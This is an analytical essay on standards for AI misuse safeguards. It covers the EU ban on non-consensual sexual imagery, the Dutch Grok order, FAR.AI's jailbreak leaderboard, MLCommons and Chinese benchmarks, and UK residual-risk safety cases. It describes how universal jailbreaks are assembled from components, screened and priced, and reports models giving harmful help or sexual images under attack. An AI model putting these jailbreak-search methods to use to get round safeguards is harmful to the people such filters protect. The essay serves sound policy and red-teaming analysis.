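*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the European Union's AI Act. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or realistic material showing such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies unless the person has given consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a legitimate reason for making it.

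Read alone, these provisions seem to ban any system that can produce such an image. A further paragraph narrows them. Putting a system on the market is "only prohibited" in two situations:

- Making such material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and "correct observed or reported misuse".

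An app sold for undressing people therefore breaks the law whatever filters it has. For a general image generator such as Grok, the regulation bans the absence of adequate safeguards, so a forbidden image is evidence of a breach but isn't itself one. The regulation's recitals, which explain its provisions and guide their interpretation, confirm this. According to them, the ban is proportionate partly because it requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures from providers of general systems.

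Under the recitals, "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Providers must account for circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification. Many jailbreaks would meet this description, since they need only a carefully worded prompt. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals is probably a significant modification.

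The ban requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which is in some tension with the recital, under which safeguards need only "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99 in 100 harmful requests clearly reduces the likelihood, but few people would call it reliable if users send it thousands of such requests a day. The regulation gives no number for either phrase.

The EU ban is narrower than the Dutch order in one respect. It excludes realistic images of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexual activity. It therefore probably wouldn't cover the bikini videos that *The Guardian* made, while the Dutch order can cover a sexual image that undresses someone only partly. The regulation also preserves national remedies for image rights, privacy and dignity, so a provider could satisfy the EU's test and still face a stricter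 order from a national court.

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include these bans. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that EU governments and the European Parliament each added a version, and that the final text sets out when the bans apply in more detail than either version did. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. On that day the Commission published draft guidelines on applying them, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

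Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that removing images after the damage is done was not nearly enough. The Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* records that she also said the Commission would hold providers to account if they did not make sufficient effort. Because her warning concerns effort, it fits a duty to take reasonable measures better than a duty to guarantee a result.

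### Who must prove what

Under a duty of result, the person bringing the case has to prove only that the system produced the forbidden output, however good the provider's safeguards were. A duty of reasonable measures also requires someone to show whether the safeguards were good enough, and the provider holds nearly all the evidence. An outsider can test prompts but cannot see the filter's thresholds, its logs or the provider's own test results.

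The Amsterdam judge required Offlimits only to raise plausible doubts about the safeguards. The companies then had to show concretely that the safeguards worked, which they failed to do. This division of the burden of proof is sensible because Offlimits could not have proved a general failure rate, and xAI could have produced test results if it had good ones.

Repeating a few prompts was never likely to be enough. A single success proves that a filter can fail, while a single refusal proves very little, since the next attempt may succeed. Even if a filter missed one attempt in 100, it would refuse 300 attempts in a row about 5% of the time:

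0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A provider would therefore need about 300 refusals in a row to be reasonably confident that the miss rate for that kind of request was below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it was below 0.1%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real users.

The EU ban does not specify who has to prove that safeguards are inadequate. Since the lack of adequate safeguards is part of the offence, an authority seeking to fine a provider would presumably have to prove it. But the recital's word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider without test results will be in a weak position. The recitals also partly address the testing problem that xAI raised. They treat red teaming to check compliance with the ban as a legitimate use of a system, in connection with the exception for reasons that national law recognises. Where national law allows such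 tests, a provider will find it harder to say that it could not check.

### What one successful jailbreak shows

The judge in Amsterdam considered the quality of xAI's safeguards when deciding whether to grant the order, but under the order's wording, their quality doesn't affect whether xAI owes a penalty. Read literally, the order makes a single undressing image of one Dutch resident enough for xAI to owe a day's penalty, whether a teenager got it with a plain request or an expert spent a month on it. Unlike the order against UPC, it has no exception for a provider that took all reasonable measures. The judge wrote that the companies would owe nothing if they had really made the images impossible, as they claimed.

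Under the EU ban, the same image would start an investigation. The authority would ask whether other people could reproduce it, whether the provider should have foreseen the method, and what the provider did after learning of it. A jailbreak that works for anyone who copies a sentence from a forum would count heavily against the provider. An image that an expert obtained once and could not reproduce might not count at all, because the outcome has to be "reproducible".

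Offlimits' video would be strong evidence under either standard. The request was in plain language, and Offlimits said that both free and paid accounts still easily produced illegal images. The case is therefore little guide to how a Dutch court would treat a provider whose filter stopped every ordinary user and failed only against a skilled attacker. Such a provider could honestly say that a complete guarantee is impossible, and it would not have weakened that argument by claiming to have achieved one.

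### Whether a daily penalty is a price

A penalty is meant to make a company obey the order, but a rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business. The penalties reach their €10 million cap after 100 days in breach. The order still binds xAI after that, but more breaches incur no further penalty unless Offlimits goes back to court.

Charging by the day also has an odd effect on incentives. Suppose that forbidden images get through at random, at an average of *m* a day, and that Offlimits can prove every one of them. The expected penalty for one company per day is then

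€100,000 × (1 − e^(−*m*)).

| Average forbidden images per day | Expected penalty per day |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | €100,000 |
| 10 | just under €100,000 |
| 1 | about €63,000 |
| 0.1 | about €9,500 |
| 0.01 | about €1,000 |

When the penalty does not depend on the number of prohibited images, a provider that cuts that number from 1,000 a day to 10 spares almost all the victims but saves no money. It saves money only when the number approaches zero. If it doubts that it can get that low, its cheapest choices are to withdraw the function or to stop improving the filter and pay the penalty. A penalty per image would reward partial progress, but the provider and the victims would have to count the images.

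Still, X may not simply pay the fines and carry on, because the order requires it to stop offering Grok while the breach lasts. A company that openly paid to continue would risk a higher penalty, and Hoving said after the ruling that there can be higher fines if these are not high enough. The EU's fines can be much larger for a company with a high turnover, but they are a weak deterrent to small leaks for a different reason. A provider with adequate safeguards owes nothing for the images that get past them.

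### The arguments for each duty

Providers can argue that a duty of result punishes careful and careless companies alike, since even a company that spends heavily on safeguards will eventually break the law when someone deliberately abuses its system. Liberal.gr's *Ολλανδία* reports that xAI's lawyers told the Dutch court that the company should not be punished for malicious users' acts. xAI has also tried to hold users responsible elsewhere. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, while other people were suing xAI on the theory that it was responsible.

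Providers repair weaknesses once they know about them, so a rule based on how quickly they respond gives them and their critics a reason to share findings. xAI asked Offlimits for its prompts so that it could make such repairs. Hoving found the request outrageous, saying that victims were not guinea pigs in a social experiment and that a company should assess the risks before releasing a product. He is right that the assessment should come first, but withholding the details also delays the repair of a known weakness.

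The victims' best argument is that a company can always choose not to offer the function, even if no filter can prevent all abuse of it. xAI chose to release a tool that edits photographs of strangers, earns money from it and can switch it off. The person in the photograph had no part in that decision and can't prevent the image. Blocking 999 other images does little to help that person. If some risk is unavoidable, it is fairer to put it on the company that created it and can price it, insure against it or withdraw the product.

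This argument convincingly answers the impossibility defence for a function like undressing people in photographs, because the public loses little if a provider removes it. Even then, removing it without blocking legitimate edits may be hard, since swimwear shops and people editing pictures of themselves use the same image editor. The argument is much weaker when the dangerous ability is part of what makes the whole system useful. A model that can help a chemistry student or repair computer code contains knowledge that someone could misuse, and a provider required to prevent every misuse could be sure of complying only by withdrawing the model.

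## Standards that require resistance to known and cheap attacks

No provider can stop every jailbreak, but customers and regulators can reasonably expect a provider to stop the ones its competitors already stop. Even if xAI was right that nobody can guarantee full compliance, that doesn't excuse falling short of this standard.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests models for many developers before release, turned this view into a written standard in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set out the Minimal Standard for Safeguards 1.0 and report how four leading models did against it. They concede that deciding how much security is enough would take a full safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A minimum is easier to set, and theirs is that developers should use defences already common in the industry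 against attacks that are easy to obtain. They want every leading model to meet the same minimum, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

### How FAR.AI tests a model

The standard covers five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. No known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds the standard lists should reliably get usable help in any of these domains.

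The team assembled 72 harmful requests for each domain, 360 in all. Half are for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and half include an obviously harmful aim. The testers combined these requests with candidate jailbreaks built from 67 components. Most of the components came from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and the team usually reworked them because providers patch wording that circulates widely. The team drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 based on what tends to work.

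The team fixed all 1,500 candidates in advance and left out adaptive attacks, which involve trying a prompt, observing the response and revising. These can succeed where fixed attacks fail, but each needs a long search against the live model, and running that search for every candidate and request would have taken too many resources. A model can therefore meet the standard and still do badly against an attacker who learns from refusals.

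To save money, the team first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least four went on to 24 more, and those that worked on at least half of these went on to the full 72. A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72, so one that works on 53 dangerous requests doesn't count. Cunningham's team used a stricter definition, which required answers to all eight of its target questions.

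Language models judged whether each answer complied, kept to the request and contained enough of the expected harmful content. On 600 answers that humans also labeled, the judges counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the published counts are probably too low. The team did not assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

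### Two models that failed and two that held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

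Expert guidance made a large difference, even though the expert had not tuned the candidates to any particular model. About 6% of the random candidates worked universally on Grok in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Each model did worst in largely the same domains in both searches, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

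Biology was an exception to the weak results, because random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked nearly all the biological ones before the model generated anything, but none of the cyber ones. This supports FAR.AI's claim that the weaker companies could do better, because Google evidently had a filter that it had not extended to every domain. Similarly, Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks in biology that the expert's candidates had exposed in version 4.3, but it had about as many as before, or more, in the other four domains.

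A test needs jailbreaks because plain requests alone would make Gemini look as safe as GPT. The team sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times and counted those that got a harmful answer at least once. The count was zero for Claude, one each for GPT and Gemini, and 15 for Grok.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages. The team divided what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and the average treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend on finding the first one:

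expected cost ≈ price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

They assume that the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the rest on 103 requests. The larger number is there to establish reliability. With 103 requests, a candidate whose true success rate is only 75% has about a 5% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 85% has about an 80% chance. If a share *s* of candidates survives the screen, the average number of requests per candidate is

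8 + 95*s*.

Suppose one candidate in ten survives, one in 50 proves universal, and each request costs ten cents. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 requests per candidate and tries 50 candidates, for a total cost of about $88. The redundancy factor raises this estimate when the successful candidates resemble one another, because an attacker who misses their shared idea won't find any of them.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. An attacker who skips the screen pays much more, up to $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini. The costs depend heavily on the assumed attacker, although the models ranked the same under every setting the team tried. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they show relative difficulty better than they show what a criminal would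 pay.

FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise than the technical report. It describes a $58 attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. The report counts jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology.

### When the search finds nothing

No successes in 1,000 attempts does not mean a success rate of zero. As with the 300 refusals needed to show a miss rate below 1%, the test only sets an upper bound. If each random candidate works independently with probability *p*, setting the chance of 1,000 failures equal to 5% gives

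*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after *n* failures is roughly 3/*n*.

The bound applies only to candidates drawn at random from the same pool. It does not cover adaptive attacks, or fixed ones built from components that FAR.AI left out. Even within the pool it leaves a good deal of room, since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000 working jailbreaks. (This is approximate, because the team spread its draws evenly over 23 types of attack.)

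Timm and colleagues use the same rule to calculate a minimum cost for finding a jailbreak. If at most three candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. They conclude with 95% confidence that a universal jailbreak of Claude or GPT in any domain, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 to find.

This overstates what the statistics can show, because the rule bounds the average cost and some attackers will be lucky. At a success rate of exactly 0.3%, about one attacker in four would find a working candidate within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost. The figure is also $14,200 for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. That uniformity is suspicious, because the formula uses each model's own price and screening should make failures much cheaper. It is safer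 to read the result as "thousands of dollars, given this toolkit". FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares the $58 average from one method with the $14,200 bound from another. If the second method is used for both, the bound is roughly 70 to 140 times the estimates for Grok.

### MLCommons grades models against a reference

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, measures how much safety a model loses under attack. As Goel, Parrish and colleagues explain in *AILuminate Security* (2025), the draft version 0.5 begins with 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. The testers send the plain prompts to a model, then send versions disguised by publicly known jailbreak techniques, and compare the shares of safe answers:

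resilience gap = safe share without attack − safe share under attack.

Across 39 open-weight text models, the average share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Every model's score fell, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

Models can have a small gap and still do badly under attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the twelve categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe share under attack, because the models had done poorly on it even without an attack. MLCommons therefore reports the safe shares with and without an attack as well as the gap. The average across techniques also understates what an attacker could achieve, because the benchmark weights all techniques equally, while an attacker would choose the most effective one.

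Every grade except the top one is relative to a reference model. A model is graded "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts, another model could do so for 29% and still be "Good". The top grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe answers, and no model earned it.

The automated judge was also unreliable. In a check on attacked prompts, it passed 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. At that rate, a model that never gave an unsafe answer under attack would still appear to do so about 30% of the time. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge is not good enough for a final version but argue that it is consistent enough to compare models. They also say the grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They planned a final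 version for early 2026, but MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a draft in June.

### China's numerical pass marks

China has gone further than the benchmarks by setting pass marks for AI services open to the public. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, which the standards committee TC260 published under the same title in February 2024. Under TC260-003, providers were to assess their services and submit the results when they filed with the authorities. The new standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, notes that such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators rely on them.

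At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. These include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, age discrimination, breach of copyright and unhelpful medical information. The provider draws the test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must update every month. Separate banks contain at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. According to Tech Jack Solutions, assessors ask the model 1,000 questions in the test for listed risks and 300 in the refusal test, where it must refuse at least 95%. On these figures, a model could pass with 100 risky outputs in the first test and 15 answers to questions it should have refused in the second.

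The standard sets higher pass marks for training data. At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, and at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software.

A single overall percentage gives every failure the same weight, however serious. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 50 on one risk, a model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5% overall. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about someone's home region, but it would be a poor target for incitement to terrorism, which is on the same list of risks.

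The questions also don't have to be jailbreaks. The rules for the question banks specify topics, languages and formats, and a separate clause requires providers to monitor inputs for attacks but sets no pass mark. Tests of this kind can be very easy to pass. Grok 4.5 refused about 96% of FAR.AI's plain requests, with a request counted as refused only if all ten attempts failed. Grok would have passed the Chinese refusal test if it had used those requests, even though one in sixteen random jailbreaks unlocked most of at least one domain.

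The Chinese standard is better designed than FAR.AI's in one respect, because it also tests whether a model refuses harmless questions. Its bank of questions that a model should answer covers subjects such as Chinese history, religion and gender, on which a cautious provider might refuse everything. FAR.AI's requests are all harmful, so a model that refused every chemistry question, even a homework question, would get a perfect score in that domain.

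### Training to the test

Developers can raise their scores on a fixed list of attacks without making their models much safer. The Chinese standard comes close to recommending this. It suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again, but it does not require new questions for the second test. Updating the bank every month helps, but a provider that writes its own questions still knows them before the test.

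MLCommons guards against the problem by keeping its attack techniques secret, including the names of the papers they came from. The underlying prompts are less well protected because they come from a public practice set. FAR.AI redacts successful jailbreaks from its public report but gives developers an unredacted version so they can fix the weaknesses. A developer could use that version to block those exact prompts and leave similar ones working.

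FAR.AI's best protection against developers who patch only previously tested attacks is the size of its pool. With more than 100 million combinations, FAR.AI can draw a new 1,000 for each test, so those developers would gain little. To do well, a developer would have to recognise the components in new combinations, which would also help against real attackers who use them. Developers still have an incentive to neglect attacks outside the pool.

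### How much a pass is worth

Five days after FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped write the standard that this model had just met. The article doesn't date the jailbreak, so OpenAI may have fixed it before FAR.AI's test in mid-July. But the test can't rule out a universal jailbreak, because the failure of 1,500 candidates is only weak evidence about other methods. The article also mentions an alleged narrow jailbreak that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, so a model could have many narrow ones and still pass.

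FAR.AI replies that the standard was never meant to certify anyone, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls it "a floor, not a clean bill of health". This is a good answer, since a minimum standard doesn't have to predict every later jailbreak. Failing is much more informative than passing because it shows that an attack with widely available components works and that at least one competitor has a defence, which is enough to justify demanding a repair. The announcement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems and concentrate their limited testing budgets on the weakest models.

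It is debatable whether this floor is minimal. Only two of the four companies met it, and Timm and colleagues attribute those two companies' success to more than a year of work on layered defences. That seems more like current best practice than a minimum. Timm and colleagues answer that the methods are public, so a latecomer doesn't have to repeat the research. Google's uneven coverage supports their argument, though a small developer might still struggle to pay for several filters and the staff to maintain them.

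A minimum standard based on what competitors do also changes when they do. If the leading companies improve, a model that passed last year may fail this year, which is reasonable because cheap attacks improve too. But if they all dropped an expensive filter to save money, competitors' practice would no longer be a reason to require it, even though a chemical weapon would be just as dangerous. Comparing companies can therefore identify negligent ones without establishing whether even the best company's model is safe enough to release.

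## Standards based on the risk that remains

To judge whether even the best company's model is safe enough, someone has to estimate the residual risk, meaning the harm people are still expected to do with it once all safeguards are in place. On this view, a filter is robust enough if the residual risk falls below a stated level, so the required robustness depends on what the filter guards against. A filter against help with nerve agents must be much harder to beat than a filter against insults, which can let a good deal through. In its minimum standard, FAR.AI deliberately leaves the assessment of residual risk to a full safety case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a detailed account of what such a case could contain.

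### Five steps from a rule to a decision

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) divides the evaluation into five steps. The developer first turns a rule for users into a requirement for its safeguards, so that "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind.

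It then lists its safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system, and some keep the other safeguards working as attackers learn. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.

The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards work, from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. The Institute wants outsiders to produce this evidence or at least check it. Because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that did well in testing, the developer must plan to repeat the assessment after release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and writes down why. The Institute sees value in showing this reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive parts.

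A developer that follows these steps commits to a target before it sees the results, which makes the target harder to move later. But the steps don't specify a level of risk, and the developer both chooses the requirement and judges whether it has met it. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later paper from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the question of what to measure and what threshold would match a given level of risk.

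### The claim in the example safety case

The Institute's answer is a worked example, written with outside researchers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer must argue that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold *T*, which could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. Expected harm is the average across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten deaths.

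The attackers in the example are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must argue separately that its assistant would not add serious risk in any other way, for instance by helping experts.

Threat specialists write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask. This is manageable when there are only a few ways to cause the harm. When there are many, as with malicious software, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If users cannot get the AI's help with those, they probably cannot get it with the others either.

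### Measuring the effort to get through

Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each person has had answered after each hour. They may take the requests in any order, reword them, split them up and combine pieces from several conversations. A grader scores each result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives). Each person's record forms a curve. One person might have five requests answered after 20 hours and 30 after 100 hours, while another might never get any answered.

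Account bans complicate the measurement because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends little time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell red-teamers when they would have been banned, and add the time needed to get a new account to their recorded effort. A separate red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If someone spends 30 hours on jailbreaks and triggers four bans at five hours each, the recorded effort is 50 hours.

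The test must also correct for how quickly red-teamers can use a jailbreak before it is patched. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours against newly found jailbreaks. A novice with a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers a day, since the rest of the project also takes time, so the patch may arrive before they get far. A red-teamer with the same jailbreak could get answers to the whole list in an afternoon. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

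The developer combines all the curves into one estimate of how long people would need to get any given number of requests answered.

### From hours to expected harm

To turn hours into harm, the developer needs estimates from experts. They estimate how many attempts people make each year (*a*), how much damage a successful one does (*D*), how long attackers are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with time. The yearly risk is

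*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds and *f*(*t*) describes how attempts vary in length. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, and this has to stay below *T*.

Safeguards affect the result only by making an attempt take longer. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting round the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 20. The safeguards reduce harm to the extent that people give up between those days. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, presumably including the one that the assistant affects risk only through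 the time an attempt takes. They say that a developer can err on the side of caution in each assumption.

A simplified version shows how the pieces fit together. All the numbers in it are invented, and it leaves out the attackers who would have succeeded without AI, whom the full model subtracts:

expected harm per year = attempts × share who persist × chance that success leads to harm × size of the harm.

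"Success" here means getting the assistant's help. Suppose that 100 people a year begin a serious attempt, that getting through the safeguards takes 50 hours, and that 10% of them persist that long. One in 100 of those who get through goes on to cause harm, at a cost of $1 billion each time. The expected harm is

100 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $100 million a year.

Suppose the threshold is $20 million, and the developer improves its classifiers until getting past them takes 100 hours instead of 50. How much this helps depends on how quickly attackers give up.

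| Invented pattern of persistence | Share left at 50 hours | Share left at 100 hours | Expected harm per year at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 hours, nine in ten of those remaining give up | 10% | 1% | $10 million |
| Doubling the effort halves the number who persist | 10% | 5% | $50 million |
| Eight in 100 never give up, and the rest soon do | 10% | about 8% | about $80 million |

The doubled effort brings the risk below the threshold only in the first case. Even if a red team measures the hours carefully, the developer won't know from this which row describes its situation, because red-teamers are paid to continue, while real attackers continue or stop for their own reasons.

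### When the estimates span orders of magnitude

The other inputs are at least as uncertain. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that the number of attempts, the share who persist and the size of the harm are each within a factor of about three of the figures used above. With the same confidence, they can place the chance that success leads to harm only within a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the original $100 million runs from about $5 million to $2 billion. The $20 million threshold is inside that range, so the calculation can't show whether the model meets it.

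The chance that success leads to harm contributes most to this uncertainty. If the developer knew exactly what share of attackers persist, the range would still run from about $6 million to $1.7 billion. If it knew exactly how often success leads to harm, the range would shrink to between about $14 million and $730 million. Different invented ranges would give a different ranking, which is why the Frontier Model Forum describes sensitivity analysis as a way to find which factors matter most for the residual risk. But it is hard for any developer to estimate the chance that a novice with good instructions goes on to cause a catastrophe, because such attacks are so rare.

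Wide uncertainty also raises the expected harm. If the figures in the example are medians, the average outcome is about $560 million a year rather than $100 million, because the unlikely cases in which several inputs are bad at once add so much to the average. The claim in the safety case concerns expected harm, so the developer has to compare this average with *T*. With the same uncertainty, even the best row in the table exceeds the threshold, at about $56 million. A developer that multiplies its best guesses together will tend to understate the risk.

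Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious inputs where the truth is unknown, but warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. In the example, taking the pessimistic end of all four ranges gives an estimate of more than $30 billion a year, and a developer that reasoned this way would release almost nothing.

The calculation is much more useful for comparing safeguards. The number of attempts, the size of the harm and the chance that success leads to it are the same whichever filter the developer picks, so they cancel out. A filter that reduces the share who persist from 10% to 5% halves the expected harm, whether that harm was $5 million or $2 billion. The developer can then compare that reduction with the cost of the filter. When deciding whether to release, the developer can honestly do no more than check whether the answer changes within the plausible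 range and, if it does, say which guess it depends on.

### Keeping a released model below the threshold

Test results from before a release can go out of date quickly, because many more people look for jailbreaks after it. In the example safety case, the red team keeps working throughout the deployment. It searches social media, follows new research and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. The developer feeds the results into the risk model and, if the forecast is heading above *T*, has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

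Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, but they tested it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers still needed time to complete their projects, so one month would be fast enough. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news.

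The grace period also helps only against slow harms. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about threats that take a few days or less. Grok users could quickly make a sexual image of a stranger, so a month's delay would not have helped the people pictured.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in practice. AI Safety Level 3 was Anthropic's name for its protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations, where speed matters less. If it learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case for safety, a designated officer must investigate and take corrective action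 within 30 days.

Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that adding harmless training examples would fix this. Without such a fix, weekly patches could gradually make a model useless to biologists.

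Outsiders will find some jailbreaks before the developer does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have backed public programmes for reporting them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warned that sorting through the reports could take a lot of resources.

### How companies and the EU word the level

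None of the main developers' published tests sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, as the example safety case does. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model for weapons of this kind. In its safeguards report, the company said it could not set a precise target because no solid statistics exist for the risk. It interpreted the phrase as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings that would require it to guard against every path or stop every attack. It argued that the policy also provided for quick repairs, and so allowed for defences sometimes failing.

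This reading is reasonable, but "significant obstacles" describes the defence rather than the harm that gets past it. Anthropic gave one figure that an outsider could check. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. That would be a lot of days if a novice could get enough help in one. Anthropic considers this rate acceptable because it believes a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that a jailbreak usually makes the answers worse. The company admits it is unsure about the first point, since a novice might get a detailed plan quickly and then carry it out without further help.

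Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to keep protections at least as robust as its first classifiers of this kind. Its industry-wide recommendation, which is closer to a residual-risk test, is that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and show that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

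The recommended standard is higher for novel weapons that would otherwise require one of the world's few leading specialists. Safeguards should hold up even against well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. At this level, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The standard therefore rises with the possible harm, as it should on the residual-risk view, but much of the increase is something Anthropic doesn't commit to achieving alone.

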